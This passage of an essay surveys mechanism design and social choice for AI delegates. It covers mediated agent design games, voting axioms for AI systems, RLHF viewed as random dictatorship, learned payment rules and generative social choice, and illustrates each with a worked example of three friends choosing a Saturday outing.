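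Customers have the opposite interest. They pay 3 instead of 4 when two spiteful delegates compete over quantities, and 4.5 instead of 4 when two kind delegates compete over prices.

### The agent design game

People can choose more about an agent than its care weights. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz, describes an agent design game in which each player chooses an agent's model, instructions, tools and training. A player's payoff is what they can expect to get from the chosen agents' interaction. *Position*, an earlier version of the paper (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025), cites as a precedent Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A cooperative program did well in them only if nobody had designed its opponent to exploit it.

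In their main example, two companies use agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second company can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. The first number in each cell is the first company's payoff:

| Second company | First company: strong | First company: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
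| Strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first company always does better with the cheap model, and the second always does better with the cheap model and the tool. Each gets 3.90, although both would get more if they both used strong models and no tool.

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose changing this game with a mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet. The simplest mediator bans the tool. Both companies then choose cheap models, and the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. But the second company gets 3.85 instead of 3.90, so the ban isn't a Pareto improvement.

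A little concern for the other company would have the same effect as the ban. Giving up the tool lowers the second company's payoff by 0.05 and raises the first's by 0.72, so the second company will give it up if its care weight on the first is above 0.07. The model can include such concern because a payoff can depend on the chosen agents in any way.

A mediator can also offer payments. Suppose two agents can negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both use ordinary language, the first agent gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats differ, each gets −2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to either agent that uses ordinary language while the other uses the structured format. Ordinary language is then best for each agent whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator never pays.

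This promise is designed for selfish players. If each player puts a care weight of 0.5 on the other's payoff, the structured format becomes an equilibrium again. The first player gets 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 by staying with it, but only 6 − 1 = 5 by switching and collecting the bonus, because switching hurts the second player. A bonus of 10 would be enough to make the first player switch, but to set it, the mediator would have to know roughly how much the players care about each other.

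Another kind of mediator tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both players. Each then gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation, since a mismatch hurts both. This also works when the players like each other, and when they dislike each other as long as their care weights are above about −0.7. Without the coin, the players might randomize separately, and their average total would then be only 11/6 instead of 8.

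Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested mediators on data from bargaining between language models. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models, and their payoffs are the averages those models earned across many bargaining situations. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium had a total payoff of about 0.073. Restricting Alice and Bob to one company's models raised the total by 11%, but only after the mediator also removed an outdated model from that company's list, because including it created another equilibrium that was worse than having no mediator. Recommending a pair of models, with vouchers for those who followed the recommendation, raised the total by 30%, though the vouchers cost about a third of the gain. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures illustrate the method better than they predict current results.

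A mediator needs power over the agents, which a platform may have but an open network usually doesn't. The outcome also depends on whom the mediator is trying to help. In the first market above, a platform could ban spiteful delegates and raise the sellers' total profit from 27 to 32. But customers' gain from their purchases, measured by how much more they would have been willing to pay, would fall from 40.5 to 32, so the ban would do more harm than good. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest treating affected outsiders as players too, which would avoid this mistake.

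### Whom to count

In the Saturday outing example, the workshop beats the park by 9 to 8 if the group counts each person's base utilities once. Suppose Ana has two assistants, one for her calendar and one for travel, and both accurately report that the park is worth 6 to her. If the group adds up all the agents' reports, it counts Ana's 6 twice, and the park wins by 14 to 9.

VCG payments don't prevent this. If Ana sends two assistants, each pays 1, because the workshop would have won by 9 to 8 if either were absent. Ana therefore pays 2 for a park worth 6 to her. If she sends three, the park wins by 20 to 9 and would still win without any one of them, so she pays nothing. The others could respond by sending more assistants too, and the result would then depend on who could afford the most assistants. People without an agent would have no influence. If everyone but Chloe had one agent, the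 park would win by 8 to 4.

A group can also count concern for others twice. Suppose Ben puts a care weight of 0.5 on Ana, and the workshop is worth 8 to Chloe instead of 5. The base utilities add up to 8 for the park and 12 for the workshop. If Ben's delegate reports his full utilities of 5 and 4, the totals are 11 and 12, so the workshop still wins. But if the software that combines the reports also has access to Ben's care weight, it may add half of Ana's utility to his report a second time. The totals are then 14 and 12, so the park wins.

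A group can avoid both errors by calculating its total as

W = Σ aₚ fₚ

where the sum runs over people, fₚ is person p's base utility, and aₚ is the weight the group has chosen for it. Additional agents for the same person add nothing to this sum, an agent that serves two people fills in two entries, and a person without an agent still has one. Delegates report base utilities and care weights separately. Care weights can affect the total only through aₚ, which is 1 if the group counts everyone once and p's effective weight if it counts full utilities. Goals that a developer or principal gave a delegate for strategic reasons don't enter the sum.

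The rule requires someone to check which agents belong to whom. It also doesn't make reports honest. That would need something like the externality-free payments described earlier.

### Voting axioms for AI systems

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule that takes a request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and produces an output. Preferences can take any form, including a sentence in plain English, as long as they show which of two outputs a person prefers. Ben could therefore write that he wants Ana to enjoy herself. The model allows interdependent utilities, but it doesn't separate his concern for her from what he wants for himself.

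That separation affects whether a system passes the tests Bachmann and colleagues propose. One test is participation, which requires that nobody does worse by stating their preferences. If Ben says nothing about the outing, the park wins by 6 to 5. If he reports his base utilities, the workshop wins by 9 to 8, and his full utility falls from 5 to 4. A group that counts everyone's base utility once can therefore give a caring person a reason to stay silent. If Ben reports his full utilities instead, taking part can't hurt him, but Ana's base utility then counts 1.5 times.

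Another test is anonymity, which requires a rule to treat all reports alike, whoever sent them. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, a system can pass this test by ignoring everyone, and people whom a decision affects more may deserve more weight. Anonymity also makes Ana's extra assistants more effective, because an anonymous rule can't take into account that they all represent her, so the group has to combine their reports before applying the rule.

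For a series of decisions, Bachmann and colleagues suggest proportionality, which means that a group making up a given share of the people should be able to influence at least that share of the decisions. Two of the three friends prefer the workshop based on their base utilities, but two prefer the park based on their full utilities. If the friends choose a plan every Saturday, counting Ben's fondness for Ana therefore changes which plan gets two Saturdays out of three.

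Because AI systems are complex and often random, Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring how often a system violates an axiom instead of requiring proof that it never does. They also want collective input at earlier stages, such as deciding whether to build a system and which data to train it on. They leave open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each deserves.

### Choosing a model's behaviour without payments

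A developer who trains one model for many people chooses how it will answer a huge number of requests. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this problem by describing each option with a list of numerical features. A person's utility is a weighted sum of the features. For each request, the model chooses between two options, and the difference between their features (first minus second) is multiplied by (p − ½), where p is the probability that the model chooses the first. The average of these products over all requests is the model's impact, which has one number per feature. A person's gain over a model that chooses at random is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

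In the choice between the park and the workshop, for example, the features could be Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's base utilities. The park's features minus the workshop's are (6, −2, −5), so a model that always chooses the park has an impact of (3, −1, −2.5). A selfish Ben has weights of (0, 1, 0) and loses 1. If he puts a care weight of 0.5 on Ana, his weights are (0.5, 1, 0) and he gains 0.5.

This framework can therefore represent concern for others if the features record what happens to each person, though there are exceptions. For example, if Ben dislikes having a lower total gain than Ana over all requests, his utility isn't a weighted sum of impacts, because the weight he gives to her gains changes when he moves ahead of her.

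The achievable impacts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Finding the best total is then a standard optimization problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues also identify rules under which no one gains by lying. One is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what that person wants. They prove that a single trained model can match the average effects of random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as desired.

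Under random dictatorship, Ben has no reason to lie about his preferences, even if he cares about Ana. His report matters only if he is picked, and then reporting truthfully gets him the option he most prefers. There are also no payments for him to manipulate. But the rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If an option makes Ana and Ben each better off by 1 and Chloe worse off by 100, it is still chosen two thirds of the time.

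According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, a model trained with standard RLHF has the same average effects as picking a labeller at random for each question and copying that person's choice, provided that people label the same mix of questions the model later faces. A person's influence is therefore proportional to the number of comparisons they label, and people who label none have no influence. When labels also reflect how strongly people feel, labellers benefit from exaggerating.

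A designer can limit how much a collective choice harms any one person. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Without a limit, some people were worse off than they would have been with random answers, whether the method was maximizing total welfare, RLHF or random dictatorship. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare removed the worst losses but lowered the average, mostly because satisfying a few people's wishes greatly reduced the welfare of others.

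They also consider a limit based on public spirit. It allows the group to impose a loss on someone if

(1 − γ) × (the person's loss) ≤ γ × (the average gain)

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures public spirit. Moving from the park to the workshop costs Ana 6 and raises the average base utility by only 1/3, so γ would have to be at least 0.95. This represents a general concern for society but not Ben's fondness for a particular friend. The designer also chooses γ, which may differ from how much people really care.

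### Payment rules learned from data

Researchers can train a neural network to produce a payment rule instead of designing one by hand. *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this work. A common method trains the network to raise revenue while keeping regret low, where regret is the most that a bidder could gain by lying. The paper's formula measures this gain by the bidder's own value minus their own payment.

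A rule can pass that test and still reward a caring person for lying. VCG has zero regret by this measure, yet Ben's lie about the outing raised his full utility from 3 to 5. Researchers could put full utilities into the formula and train the network on people with many different care weights. That would detect Ben's lie, but the theorem still implies that payments usually can't make honesty ex post optimal when care weights are private, so the network might only reduce the gain from lying.

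Even when bidders are selfish, training can make a rule seem better at discouraging lies than it is, because the computer has to search for the most profitable lie and may miss it. An and Du list guaranteeing that bidders can't gain by lying as an open problem, along with designing rules that still work when the bidders change.

Their review also describes an auction by Paul Dütting and co-authors in which several advertisers' language models write one advertisement together. The models bid for influence over each next word, so a single sentence about Hawaii might advertise both an airline and a resort. Here, too, a bidder who wanted a rival to pay more could have a reason to bid dishonestly.

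### Statements that a group can share

People often have to agree on a text, but a ballot can't list every possible text. In generative social choice, which Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and co-authors proposed in 2023, a language model writes candidate statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them. An algorithm then selects a short list and assigns each person to a statement. If the model's answers are accurate, the list is representative in the sense that no group large enough to deserve its own statement has members who would all prefer the same alternative to the statements they were assigned.

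These predictions can include concern for others. For example, Ben may like a statement because it speaks for Ana, but the algorithm might then assign him to that statement and leave his own views unrepresented. In the model, each person's satisfaction also depends only on the statement assigned to them. The model therefore can't represent Ben wanting Chloe to have a voice as well, because his satisfaction would then depend on the whole list.

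The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and co-authors presented in 2024, helps small groups find a common statement. Each member writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule chooses one. The members then criticize it, and the system drafts a revision. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members also tended to agree more after the process.

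The predicted rankings can reflect members' concern for others only if members mention it in writing, and they don't show how strongly someone objects. A preference of 56% is a modest advantage over human mediators. A statement that people endorse may also not settle a practical decision. The change in people's opinions is a deeper problem for the models in this field, because most of them treat preferences as fixed before the group meets.

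### Shared values and norms

In *Modeling Socially Embedded Agents & AI*, Edelman and Tan object that economics, game theory and social choice treat people as "context-free", with preferences that exist before any shared values or norms. A model that makes Ben's utility depend on Ana's links the two people, but it doesn't explain where the link came from or when it should change.

Suppose the friends have a norm of taking turns, and this Saturday is Chloe's turn. Ben chooses the workshop, although the park gives him a higher full utility. We could explain this with a care weight on Chloe that rises every third week. But if Dora joins the group, those weights don't cover her, while anyone who understands the norm knows that she should now choose every fourth Saturday.

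Edelman and Tan also think good deliberation can inspire people to want new things. If Ana has never tried a workshop, she may value it at 0 and only discover that she loves it by going. A rule that takes her utilities as given provides no reason to suggest that she try it. They add that companies have learned to exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences, as when social media platforms encourage compulsive use.

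They propose new versions of the standard theories that treat people as members of a society with shared values, norms and beliefs. Language models could help by interviewing large numbers of people about these. In 2025, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and co-authors proposed a related idea, full-stack alignment, which would jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value. It relies on "thick" models of value, which distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and represent norms explicitly. A delegate using such a model would learn what each of the friends likes, and also that they take turns and why.

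The usual reply is that the standard theories offer guarantees. Someone designing a VCG mechanism can prove that honesty is best for selfish people, and can see from the proof why this result fails for Ben. Edelman and Tan accept that formal guarantees matter and that alternatives to the standard theories have tended to be less useful for designing institutions. They expect their approach to lead to new guarantees, but they don't yet provide any.

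I think the reply is right about the present, but it overstates the advantage. A guarantee that holds only for selfish people is of little use to a group of friends, and most of the ways to fix it for people who care about one another need information that the group may not have. But shared values can be misused in a way that reported preferences can't. A delegate that has decided what the friends collectively value could overrule Chloe by telling her that she shares the value too. Before relying on such a delegate, the friends would need to give Chloe a way to say that she doesn't share it.
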